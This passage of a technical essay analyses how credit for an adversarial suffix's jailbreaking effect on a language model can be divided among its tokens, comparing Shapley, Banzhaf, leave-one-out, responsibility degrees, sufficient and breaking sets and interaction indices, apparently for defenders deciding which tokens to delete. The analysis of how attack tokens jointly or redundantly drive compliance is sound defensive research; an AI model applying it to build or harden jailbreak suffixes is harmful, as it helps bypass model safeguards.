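For long suffixes, however, the coin tosses mostly produce coalitions of medium size. In a suffix of twenty tokens, 83% of the coalitions that a given token can join have between 7 and 12 members. The Shapley value gives those six sizes a combined weight of only 30%. If all twenty tokens are necessary, a token matters only when the other nineteen are present, so its Banzhaf value is 1/524,288, while its Shapley value is 1/20. The twenty Banzhaf values add up to about 0.00004, even though the full suffix always works.

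The difference arises because the Banzhaf value divides the dividend of each group T by 2^(|T|−1), while the Shapley value divides it by |T|. The Banzhaf value uses that divisor because a token in T completes the group in a fraction 1/2^(|T|−1) of the coalitions it can join. Both divisors are 2 for a pair, but for a group of ten the Banzhaf divisor is 512 and the Shapley divisor is 10.

Both rules are what Liu and colleagues call semivalues, weighted averages of marginal contributions in which the weights depend only on the size of the coalition. Leave-one-out and the effect of a token by itself are semivalues too. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, null player and additivity. The Shapley value is the only one that also satisfies efficiency, by the uniqueness proof. An analyst who does not need the scores to add up to the total effect has much less reason to prefer the Shapley value.

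### Do the axioms suit explanation?

Shapley's axioms were meant for players who share a payoff, and fairness does not apply to tokens. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that good properties in game theory do not necessarily make a good explanation. It particularly criticizes additivity, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning when explaining a single prediction, and quotes a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient".

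Without additivity, other rules become possible. Kumar and colleagues consider one that gives null players 0 and divides the total equally among everyone else. In the running example, each token would get 1/3, which ignores the special role of a. They accept that we learn little from this rule about a model whose inputs add up, because every input that matters gets the same score. But they argue that the Shapley value can be equally uninformative for models whose inputs interact. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share of the prediction, however large or small that input is.

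This last example is less worrying for suffixes, because a token is either present or absent and has no size to ignore. If a suffix needs all its tokens, equal scores seem reasonable. Averaging over requests also gives additivity a practical meaning. Still, an analyst explaining one suffix on one request might reasonably ask why other games are relevant.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms still single out the Shapley value of a game v even when applied only to games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of v. A subgame is the same game with some players permanently ignored. For a suffix, this means scoring only tokens from a chosen subset. Additivity then has to hold only for games built from parts of the suffix under study.

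*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) drops additivity. It keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a token's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its value must be at least as large too. This is a natural condition for comparing requests, because a token that helps at least as much on the second request, whatever other tokens are present, should not get a lower score there.

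Dividing the total equally among the tokens that matter violates strong monotonicity. Suppose that, on a second request, b adds a further 1 to the score of every coalition it joins, as it could on a log-odds scale, and nothing else changes. The total rises from 1 to 2, so c's equal share rises from 1/3 to 2/3. But c's marginal contributions are the same as before, so strong monotonicity requires its value to stay the same.

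The running example also shows how Young's proof works. The nonzero dividends in the example belong to ab, ac and abc. Token b is not in ac, so removing the dividend of ac leaves every marginal contribution of b unchanged. By strong monotonicity, the value of b is unchanged too. In the remaining game, ab has a dividend of 1 and abc has −1, so the full suffix scores 0.

We can find c's value in this smaller game by removing ab in the same way. That leaves only abc, whose three symmetric tokens get −1/3 each. Since the smaller game's total is 0, a and b must share 1/3, and they are symmetric there, so b gets 1/6. The same reasoning gives c 1/6 in the original game, and efficiency leaves 2/3 for a. Longer suffixes require more steps, but each step removes at least one dividend, and any tokens that belong to every remaining group are symmetric.

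Young stated the theorem for games in which two coalitions with no members in common always score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores. A pair of redundant tokens breaks that condition, because each scores 1 alone and the two together still score 1. The argument above does not use the condition, so the result also covers suffixes with redundant tokens. Sarpong and Commey report that Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the widely used explanation method SHAP, based their own uniqueness theorem partly on consistency, a requirement closely related to Young's axiom.

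Young's theorem seems the best answer to the complaint about additivity, because strong monotonicity is a condition one might want an explanation to satisfy. *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (Dubey, 2018) justifies the Shapley value differently. It represents any game as a set of costly facilities whose total cost has an obviously fair division, and that division gives the Shapley value. This argument also rests on fairness, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that fairness has much to do with explanation.

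### Objections that remain without additivity

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* challenges the scores themselves.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones. It attributes the mismatch to averaging over sets of features that should not count. We can call a suffix token relevant if it belongs to some successful coalition that would fail if any one member were removed.

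If the score is yes-or-no and adding a token never undoes a success, the mismatch cannot occur. A relevant token has a positive value because it is pivotal whenever it is added just after the other members of its coalition, while an irrelevant token is never pivotal and so has a value of 0.

If adding a token can turn success into failure, a token can affect whether a suffix works and still have a Shapley value of 0. Suppose a suffix has three tokens, d, e and f, and works only with the subsets {f}, {d, e}, {e, f} and {d, e, f}. Adding d to e alone produces a success, while adding it to f alone produces a failure. These contributions of 1 and −1 have equal weight and d's other contributions are 0, so its Shapley value is 0, even though e needs either d or f to succeed. Leaving some coalitions out of the calculation would not be an obvious remedy, since a defender can submit every one of them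 as a prompt.

Kumar and colleagues also question whether people want an explanation to average many comparisons. They use the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. The temperature corresponds to a in our suffix, and the mutations to b and c. Lipton argues that the temperature is the better explanation, because neither mutation is necessary. Leave-one-out also ranks a above b and c. The Shapley value is more useful to someone who wants to know everything the attack relies on.

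In the same example, deleting b changes nothing, yet its Shapley value is 1/6, so a Shapley value should not be read as the effect of a deletion.

The values also depend on what we count as a player. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate of an input can change the scores of the others, even when the model's predictions stay the same. If we treat b and c as one block, kept or removed together, the running example has two players, both necessary, and each gets 1/2. With three separate tokens, a gets 2/3, and b and c together get 1/3. The axioms hold in both cases, so they don't determine whether to score tokens, words or longer blocks.

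## How credit is divided when tokens work jointly or can replace one another

In the running example, the Shapley values are 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c. A suffix whose tokens do not interact can have the same values, so the values alone do not show how a suffix's tokens combine to produce its effect. Computing Shapley values for some simple groups of tokens shows what else they do not determine.

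### Joint and redundant groups

Suppose a suffix works only when all k tokens of some group are present, and its other tokens do nothing. When tokens are added in random order, each member of the group is equally likely to be the one that completes it, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k.

If any one of the k tokens is enough, the suffix starts to work when the first of them is added. Each is equally likely to be first, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/k.

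As with pairs of tokens, leave-one-out gives 1 to every member of the joint group and 0 to every member of the redundant group, and testing each token alone reverses these scores. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ in both cases, because each token makes a difference for only one of the 2ᵏ⁻¹ possible subsets of the group's other members. That subset contains all the other members in the joint group and none of them in the redundant group.

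| Score of each token | All k needed | Any one of k enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/k | 1/k |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on its own | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ | 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ |

If five tokens each have a Shapley value of 0.2, the attack may require all five or only one of them, no matter which, and the Shapley values alone can't distinguish these cases. Leave-one-out divides credit badly, but it distinguishes them with one deletion, because removing a single token stops the attack only if all five are required.

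Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, make the same point with invented models that score the sentiment of reviews. One rates how a beer tastes. It gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, which requires "Tastes" and either "good" or "refreshing". This has the same structure as our running example, so the Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing", or 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the total. The equal values for "good" and "refreshing" don't show whether the model needs both words or only one.

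The coincidence is not limited to simple groups. For any game v with v(∅) = 0, we can define a second game, called its dual:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N \ S)

The dual gives each coalition the score that the full suffix loses when we remove that coalition. If the tokens in P come before token i in some order, the marginal contribution of i in the dual is

v(N \ P) − v(N \ (P ∪ {i}))

Token i contributes exactly as much in the dual game as it does in the original game when the tokens arrive in the reverse order. The Shapley value averages over all orders, including each order's reverse, so a game and its dual have the same Shapley values. The joint group and the redundant group are duals of each other, so their Shapley values are the same.

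The dual of the running example is a suffix that works when a is present, or when b and c are both present. Token a is pivotal in four of the six orders, and b and c in one each, so the Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But a is no longer necessary, so a defender who deletes it breaks the original suffix but not the dual, which still works because b and c remain.

### When part of the group is enough

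In groups between the two extremes, any q of the k tokens are enough. The pivotal token is the qth member of the group to arrive. Each member is equally likely to be qth, so its Shapley value is 1/k whatever q is. The Banzhaf value does depend on q. It is the number of ways to choose q − 1 tokens from the other k − 1, divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹. In a group of five, each token's Shapley value is always 1/5, while its Banzhaf value is 1/16 when q is 1 or 5, 1/4 when q is 2 or 4, and 3/8 when q is 3.

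| Tokens needed | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect | Effect on its own | Banzhaf value | Deletions needed to break the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |

In the three middle rows, leave-one-out and single-token tests give every token zero, although the suffix depends entirely on the group. The Shapley value at least identifies the five tokens that matter. The Banzhaf value also narrows down q, but it is the same for the two-of-five and four-of-five games, because they are duals and dual games have equal Banzhaf values.

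### One required token and its substitutes

In the running example, a needs one of two substitutes, b and c. Suppose there are r substitutes instead of two. Token a is pivotal unless it arrives before all of them, which happens in 1 of every r + 1 orders. Its Shapley value is therefore

r/(r + 1)

When a does arrive first, the next substitute to arrive is pivotal. Each of the r substitutes is equally likely to be that one, so each has a Shapley value of

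1/(r(r + 1))

| Substitutes (r) | Required token | Each substitute | All substitutes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.1 |

Tokens that can replace one another lower each other's scores. When b is the only token that can work with a, it gets 0.5. Adding three substitutes for b reduces its score to 0.05, although b works with a as well as before. This is because b gets credit only when it is added after a and before every other substitute, which happens less often as the number of substitutes grows.

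Part of the credit the substitutes lose goes to a. With many substitutes, at least one nearly always comes before a in the ordering, so a gets the credit. In a purely redundant group, the members' scores add up to 1 however many there are, so summing them undoes the dilution. Here the four substitutes' scores add up to only 0.2, whereas the substitutes would get 0.5 if scored as one block, as b and c did earlier.

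The score of token a is r² times that of each of the r substitutes, or sixteen times when r = 4. A reader could easily conclude that the attack depends on a single token. In a twenty-token suffix made up of a, four substitutes and fifteen tokens that do nothing, a minimum score of 0.1 would exclude all four substitutes.

Some shortcuts for computing Shapley values can give substitute tokens no credit. Naudot and colleagues describe a sliding-window method that computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring tokens at a time and always keeps the tokens outside the window. If b and c are too far apart to share a window, each is always present when the method scores the other, so both get 0, as they do under leave-one-out.

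### How many tokens to delete

If any q of a group's k tokens are enough for the attack to work, a defender has to delete k − q + 1 of them to stop it. That means deleting one token if the attack needs the whole group, and all k if any single token is enough. The tokens can have the same Shapley values in all these cases, so ranking them by these values doesn't show how many to delete. This is a problem for any defence that scores the tokens once and then removes a fixed number of the most influential ones.

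A defender can get further by recomputing the scores after each deletion. Deleting one of five redundant tokens raises the Shapley values of the other four from 0.2 to 0.25, and further deletions raise the remaining values to 0.33, 0.5 and 1. If the tokens only work jointly, the first deletion reduces every remaining score to 0. In the dual of the running example, deleting token a leaves b and c with 1/2 each, and deleting either of them then breaks the suffix.

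Repeatedly deleting the token with the highest Shapley value can take more deletions than necessary. Suppose a suffix has seven tokens, and any one of these pairs is enough to make it work: td, te, tf, dx, ey and fz. The Shapley value is about 0.21 for t, 0.17 for each of d, e and f, and 0.09 for each of x, y and z. A defender who follows this ranking deletes t first, then needs three more deletions because the remaining pairs, dx, ey and fz, share no tokens. Deleting d, e and f instead would break all six pairs with three deletions rather than four, so the smallest set of tokens that breaks the suffix does not include t.

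### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

One can list the sets of tokens that matter instead of scoring single tokens. A sufficient set is one that makes the suffix work when we keep it and drop all other tokens. A breaking set is one whose removal from the full suffix makes it fail. We want only the minimal sets of each kind, which are those with no superfluous tokens.

The running example has two minimal sufficient sets, ab and ac, and two minimal breaking sets, a alone and bc. Either list shows that a is indispensable and that b and c can replace each other, which the three Shapley values do not show. The dual example swaps the two lists, so its minimal sufficient sets are a alone and bc, and its minimal breaking sets are ab and ac.

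The list of minimal sufficient sets and the list of minimal breaking sets determine each other. To break the suffix, a defender must remove at least one token from every sufficient set, since any set left intact is still enough for the attack to work. For ab and ac, the defender can remove either a alone or both b and c. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) establishes this relationship for explanations of classifiers in general. It follows that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal breaking set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states.

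An analyst with one complete list can derive the other without running the model again. Finding the smallest set that overlaps with every set on a list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases. Modern solvers can still do it in practice, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023).

Finding one minimal sufficient set takes few runs if adding a token never undoes a success. One tries deleting each token in turn and leaves it out if the suffix still works. For twenty tokens, this takes twenty runs after checking that the full suffix works. In the running example, trying b before c gives ac, and trying c first gives ab. No token can be removed from the resulting set, but a different sufficient set may have fewer tokens.

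Finding a sufficient set that is guaranteed to be the smallest is much harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that this problem is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even when missing inputs always get the same baseline values. It is harder still if the set has to be sufficient whatever values the other inputs take. These results describe how the work grows with the number of inputs, so an analyst with twenty tokens and one fixed filler could in principle still run every coalition, as exact Shapley values require anyway.

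A single set can mislead as well. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a high credit score, or has a large bank balance. An applicant who meets all these conditions and sees only the set "age and purpose" can't tell whether the credit score played any role. Many tools still return only one set, as Camburu and colleagues point out. One tool they discuss returns several sets, but no two can share a member. On the running example, it would find ab and then miss ac, because both contain a.

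Complete lists of minimal sufficient sets and minimal breaking sets can be very long. If any ten of twenty tokens are enough for the attack to succeed, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets and 167,960 minimal breaking sets. The Shapley values are just 0.05 for each token, a much shorter summary that contains less information.

Sets also depend on a cutoff for what counts as success. In the earlier example of two tokens with independent effects on the log-odds, the probability of compliance was 0.119 with either token and 0.731 with both. With a cutoff of 0.5, success requires both tokens. With a cutoff of 0.1, either one is enough, so the pair is redundant instead of joint. The Shapley value requires no cutoff, and on the probability scale it is 0.362 for each token.

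Minimal sufficient sets leave out words whose effects cancel. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a review that praises a beer's appearance and smell but criticises its taste. Their model adds up the three aspects, and the good smell exactly offsets the bad taste. The minimal sufficient set contains only "amazing" and "appearance", although the model used all three aspects. The Shapley values give the other words some weight, but they don't make the cancellation obvious either. A suffix could contain a similar pair, with one token pushing the model towards refusal and another offsetting it.

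If adding a token can undo a success, deleting more tokens can restore one. The suffix with tokens d, e and f from the discussion of the axioms succeeds only when the tokens kept are {f}, {d, e}, {e, f} or {d, e, f}. Deleting e leaves d and f, which fail, so e is a breaking set. But deleting d as well leaves f, which succeeds. A defender facing such a suffix should check the exact prompt that remains after the deletions rather than assume that removing extra tokens is harmless.

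### Searching for an influential group

Analysts rarely have time to list every set of tokens. In *XPROMPT*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) search for just the one group whose joint removal changes the model's reply the most. They later published the method as *JoPA* (2025), short for joint prompt attribution.

One example is the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient". The two nouns largely determine the story, but if we remove only one, the model can guess it from the other. Each noun therefore gets a low leave-one-out score, and the highest-scoring token is "his". Removing both nouns together shows their importance, because the model can then no longer infer either one.

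The method fixes the number of tokens to remove, k, and looks for the group that maximises

p(y | x) − p(y | x without the group)

where x is the prompt and y is the model's original reply. In a suffix game, one could replace p with the compliance score. The objective is then the loss from removing the whole group, so a group that brings the score down to that of the bare request is a breaking set.

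Checking all groups would take too long for a long prompt, so the search proceeds as follows:

1. It computes once how sensitive the objective is to each token, using the gradient (the rate at which the objective changes as one weakens a token slightly).
2. It masks the k tokens with the largest gradients.
3. It picks one masked token and one unmasked token at random, favouring those with large gradients, and swaps them.
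4. It keeps the swap if the original reply has become less probable, and otherwise reverses it. It then repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times.

Chang and colleagues tested this on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. They used about 110 prompts from each of three datasets, which contained general instructions, news items and counselling conversations. They masked three tokens per prompt and measured the probability of the original reply as a fraction of its probability before masking. A lower fraction means the method found more influential tokens. Captum, the software library in the comparison, scores each token by leaving it out.

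| Model and dataset | Random tokens | Captum | Joint prompt attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| LLaMA-2, news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| LLaMA-2, counselling | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna, news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna, counselling | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

The joint search did better in all six comparisons, but only one of the gaps is large. The others may be small because redundancy is modest in most ordinary prompts, or because the search did not find the best groups. The test also somewhat favours the joint search, which optimises the quantity in the table. But its masked prompts also produced new replies that differed more from the originals in wording and meaning.

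The search took about 15 seconds per prompt on LLaMA-2, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for Captum. Most of that gap probably comes from how Captum recomputes the reply, since leave-one-out needs only one extra score per token.

None of these prompts contained an adversarial suffix, where redundancy could cause more trouble. The gradient measures the effect of weakening one token while all the others are in place. Like leave-one-out, it may therefore be close to zero for tokens that can replace each other. Suppose b and c are redundant and the search starts with two irrelevant tokens masked. Masking b instead of one of these changes nothing as long as c remains, so with a yes-or-no score the search rejects the swap and never masks b and c together. This is less likely when the score is a probability, because masking one of two substitutes usually lowers it a little.

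The result also depends on k. In the running example, k = 1 correctly gives a. With k = 2, removing ab, ac or bc breaks the suffix, so the search may return a and another token it didn't need to remove. If five tokens can replace one another and k = 3, removing any three of them has no effect. It would be sensible to start with k = 1 and increase it until the suffix fails.

The method takes far less computation than exact Shapley values, but it returns only one group of tokens and doesn't divide credit within it. It also requires gradients, which a defender who can only submit prompts doesn't have.

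### Degree of responsibility

A score can also measure how close a token is to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), begin with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, nobody was, but any supporter would have been if five others had voted differently. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility as

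1/(m + 1)

where m is the smallest number of other changes that would make the voter decisive. It is 1 for each supporter in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. If no set of changes satisfies their conditions for making someone decisive, the degree is 0.

For a suffix in which adding a token never undoes a success, m is the smallest number of other tokens we have to delete before deleting token i turns success into failure. In a joint group, deleting any one token causes failure, so each has degree 1. In a redundant group of k tokens, we first have to delete the other k − 1, so each has degree 1/k. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two people who throw rocks at a bottle and hit it at the same moment. Each thrower has degree 1/2 if one rock is enough to break the bottle, and degree 1 if it takes both.

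The degree of responsibility thus distinguishes the two cases that the Shapley value does not. It equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal breaking set that contains the token. The number of deletions needed to break a suffix is therefore the reciprocal of the highest degree among its tokens, so if that degree is 1/3, a defender must delete three tokens. In the seven-token example, d, e and f have degree 1/3, and the other four tokens, including t, have degree 1/4. The degree of responsibility therefore ranks the tokens to delete highest, whereas the Shapley value did not.

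Dilution is also milder. With one required token and four that can replace one another, the required token has degree 1 and each substitute has degree 0.25, compared with Shapley values of 0.8 and 0.05. Adding substitutes still lowers the degree of each one, but it doesn't raise the required token's degree.

The number of runs needed depends on how much redundancy there is. One can delete single tokens first, then pairs, then triples. For twenty tokens this takes 1,350 runs and finds every degree of 1/3 or more. Finding smaller degrees requires deleting larger groups, and in the worst case the number of runs again approaches the full million.

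The degree of responsibility does not reflect how many other tokens a token needs. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that a voter who decides a 1–0 election and one who helps to decide a 100–99 election both get 1, although responsibility seems more diffuse in the second case. A token that works by itself and one that needs nineteen others also both have degree 1 if deleting either breaks its suffix, but their Shapley values are 1 and 0.05. Halpern was already working on a definition based on the Shapley value to separate such cases.

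The degrees don't add up to the total effect either. The six supporters in the 6–5 election each have a degree of 1, so their degrees sum to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, even though it always lies between 0 and 1.

Responsibility also requires a yes-or-no answer to whether the suffix works, which is awkward when the answer varies. Chockler and Halpern's related notion of blame averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considers possible, and an analyst could average it over requests in the same way. A token that is decisive on 60 of 100 requests and one of two substitutes on the other 40 would have an average degree of 0.8.

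Biradar and colleagues build scores from minimal sufficient sets instead. Their Holler-Packel index counts the sets that contain a token, and their Deegan-Packel index divides one point equally among the members of each set. They also propose a Responsibility index, named after Chockler and Halpern's measure, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set containing the token. Because this index uses sufficient sets where Chockler and Halpern's measure uses breaking sets, it gives the opposite results for joint and redundant groups.

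| Score | All k needed | Any one of k enough | a, b, c in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/k | 1/k | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/k | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Holler-Packel index | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Deegan-Packel index | 1/k | 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Responsibility index | 1/k | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

The Holler-Packel index cannot distinguish joint groups from redundant ones, and the Responsibility index does not reflect the special role of *a* in the running example. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) also reports simple cases where these two indices rank inputs unsatisfactorily, and that such cases are harder to find for the Deegan-Packel index.

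These indices did well on a classifier designed to fool explanation methods. The classifier relied on race for nearly all real defendants in a criminal-justice dataset, but on other inputs for the artificial cases that SHAP creates. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, ranked race first in 41.6% of cases, while all three indices did so in more than 86%. However, Biradar and colleagues first had to find every minimal sufficient set, and they required each set to guarantee the outcome whatever values the other inputs took. Checking that guarantee would be infeasible for a twenty-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

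Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score of this kind can always add up to 1 if it treats symmetric tokens equally, gives 0 to tokens in no minimal sufficient set, and never falls unless the token loses one of its sets. For example, in a suffix of two tokens, b and c, where b works alone and c does nothing, b must get 1. In a suffix where b and c each work alone, each must get 1/2. But b's only minimal sufficient set is {b} in both suffixes, so under the third condition its score should not fall. Any score that meets the first two conditions and always adds up to 1 must therefore let substitutes reduce each other's credit.

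## Interaction indices: telling joint effects from redundant ones

Joint and redundant pairs of tokens have the same Shapley values, but they differ in how one token changes the marginal contribution of the other. In a joint pair, the second token contributes 0 without the first and 1 with it, while in a redundant pair these values are reversed. An interaction index scores each pair of tokens by averaging this change in marginal contribution over coalitions.

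The change itself is called the discrete derivative. For tokens i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, it is

Δ_ij v(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

When S is empty, this is the interaction calculated earlier for tokens d and e on three different scales. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the joint pair and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant pair. It is 0 if each token adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

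Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2024), in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games*, point out that when the score is yes-or-no and adding a player never undoes a success, 0 can mean either that the pair makes no difference to S or that one of the two turns failure into success and the other is irrelevant.

### The Shapley interaction index

The discrete derivative depends on S, so we need an average. The Shapley interaction index uses

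I_ij = Σ_{S ⊆ N \ {i, j}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δ_ij v(S)

Like the Shapley value, the interaction index gives every coalition size the same total weight, which here is 1/(n − 1) for each size from 0 to n − 2. In the running example, where a needs either b or c, the index for each pair averages over only two coalitions, the empty one and the one containing just the third token.

| Pair | Third token absent | Third token present | Interaction index |
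|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| b, c | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

The signs show that a works jointly with b and with c, and that b and c can replace each other. For the suffix with the same Shapley values but no interactions, all three indices are 0.

The index also distinguishes a game from its dual, which the Shapley value cannot do. The discrete derivative of the dual at S is minus the derivative of the original game at the coalition of all remaining tokens, N \ (S ∪ {i, j}). These two coalitions have equal weights, so every pair's index changes sign. In the dual of the running example, where either a alone or b and c together are enough, the indices are −1/2 for ab and ac and +1/2 for bc.

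*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives the index from linearity, symmetry, a dummy axiom and a recursive axiom. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains that, for pairs, the recursive axiom makes the index equal to the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. The table gives +1/2 for a and b because b gets 1/2 when a is always present, since b and c are then substitutes, and 0 when a is always absent, since nothing then works.

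This rule makes it easy to see what happens to tokens with many substitutes. Suppose token a needs any one of four other tokens. Each substitute has a Shapley value of only 0.05, but its interaction with a is 0.25, because the four substitutes share a total of 1 when a is always present. An analyst who would have dismissed these tokens for their low Shapley values is more likely to notice them by their interactions with a. The interaction between any two of the substitutes is weaker, at about −0.08.

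### Larger groups

The same rule gives the index for two members of a joint group of k tokens. With j always present, the other k − 1 tokens form a joint group and i gets 1/(k − 1). With j absent, i gets 0. The index is therefore

+1/(k − 1)

In a redundant group, token i gets 0 when j is present and 1/(k − 1) when j is absent, so the index is −1/(k − 1). The index is ±1 for a pair, ±0.25 for a group of five and about ±0.05 for a group of twenty. Each pairwise index can therefore be small even when the joint effect is extreme, as in a suffix that needs all twenty of its tokens.

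Such small values are hard to separate from noise. A discrete derivative combines four scores, so if each score has an independent standard error of 0.05, the derivative has a standard error of 0.10. Averaging over many coalitions reduces this error but takes more runs.

Scoring triples instead of pairs might reveal larger groups. The discrete derivative for three tokens is the derivative for two of them with the third present, minus the same derivative with the third absent. For a yes-or-no game with only three tokens, this equals the score of all three, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single tokens.

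| Suffix works with | Calculation | Triple index |
|---|---|---|
| all three tokens | 1 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
| any two of three | 1 − 3 + 0 | −2 |
| any one of three | 1 − 3 + 3 | 1 |

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio use these three cases to show that the index does not measure cooperation in groups of more than two. The joint and redundant triples get the same score because taking the dual reverses the sign of the index only for groups with an even number of tokens. The index stays the same for odd groups, including a group of one, where it equals the Shapley value.

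Their proposal, the coopetition index, splits the group into two blocks in every possible way and treats the blocks as a pair. For three tokens it averages over three splits, and it gives 1, 0 and −1 in the three cases above. In the running example, separating a from b and c gives 1 and the other two splits give 0, so the group abc scores 1/3. The dual scores −1/3. This index seems more useful than the triple interaction index for someone who already suspects a particular group, although it still combines a necessary token and two substitutes in one score.

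### Making interactions add up

Shapley values already add up to the suffix's total effect, so adding interaction indices changes the sum unless the indices themselves sum to zero. In the running example, the three Shapley values add up to 1 and the three pair indices to 1/2, giving 3/2 for a suffix whose total effect is 1. The excess grows with the size of the group. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that if n tokens are all necessary, the pair indices alone add up to n/2, or 10 for twenty tokens.

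This matters if we want to say what share of the attack comes from single tokens and what share from pairs, but not if we only want the sign of a pair's interaction. To find these shares, an analyst has to choose a maximum interaction order (the size of the largest groups that get a score) and divide the whole effect among groups up to that size. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) note in *SHAP-IQ* that linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency no longer determine a unique answer once groups are allowed, and that researchers have proposed different additional conditions.

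The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues adds the condition that groups below the maximum order get no credit for the effects of larger groups. With a maximum order of two, the index assigns each token the effect it has alone, v({i}) − v(∅). It assigns each pair its discrete derivative at the set of tokens that arrive before both of its members, averaged over all orders of arrival.

In the running example, no token works alone, so the single scores are 0. Either a or b comes first in two thirds of the orders, and c comes first in the remaining third. The pair ab therefore gets (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/3, and so does ac. The pair bc gets (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) = −1/3. These three scores add up to 1.

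The same numbers follow from the dividends. Shapley-Taylor divides the dividend of any larger group equally among its pairs, so abc's dividend of −1 lowers each pair's score by 1/3. The Shapley interaction index lowers each score by 1/2, which removes 3/2 instead of 1, so its scores don't sum to the total effect.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property. Suppose we try to predict the score of every coalition by adding up one number for each token in it. The Shapley values are the best such numbers if we measure the squared errors with suitable weights and require exact predictions for the empty coalition and the full suffix. Faith-Shap keeps the same weights and constraints but also allows a number for each group up to the maximum order ℓ. It chooses the scores E_T that minimise

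Σ_S μ(S) [v(S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ ℓ} E_T]²

where the weight μ(S) is proportional to 1 divided by the product of |S|, n − |S| and the number of coalitions of size |S|. In the running example with ℓ = 2, the best fit gives each token 1/6 and the pairs ab, ac and bc 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. We can check both indices by using them to predict the original scores.

| Tokens kept | v(S) | Shapley-Taylor prediction | Faith-Shap prediction |
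|---|---|---|---|
| any one token | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| a, b | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| a, c | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| b, c | 0 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor predicts the score of each single token exactly but is off by 1/3 for each pair. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 for all three single tokens and all three pairs, and its total squared error is half that of Shapley-Taylor. With a maximum order of three, both indices would equal the dividends and predict every score exactly.

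| Property | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, symmetry and dummy | yes | yes | yes |
| Scores add up to the total effect | no | yes | yes |
| Recursive axiom | yes | no | no |
| Smaller groups get none of a larger group's effect | no | yes | no |
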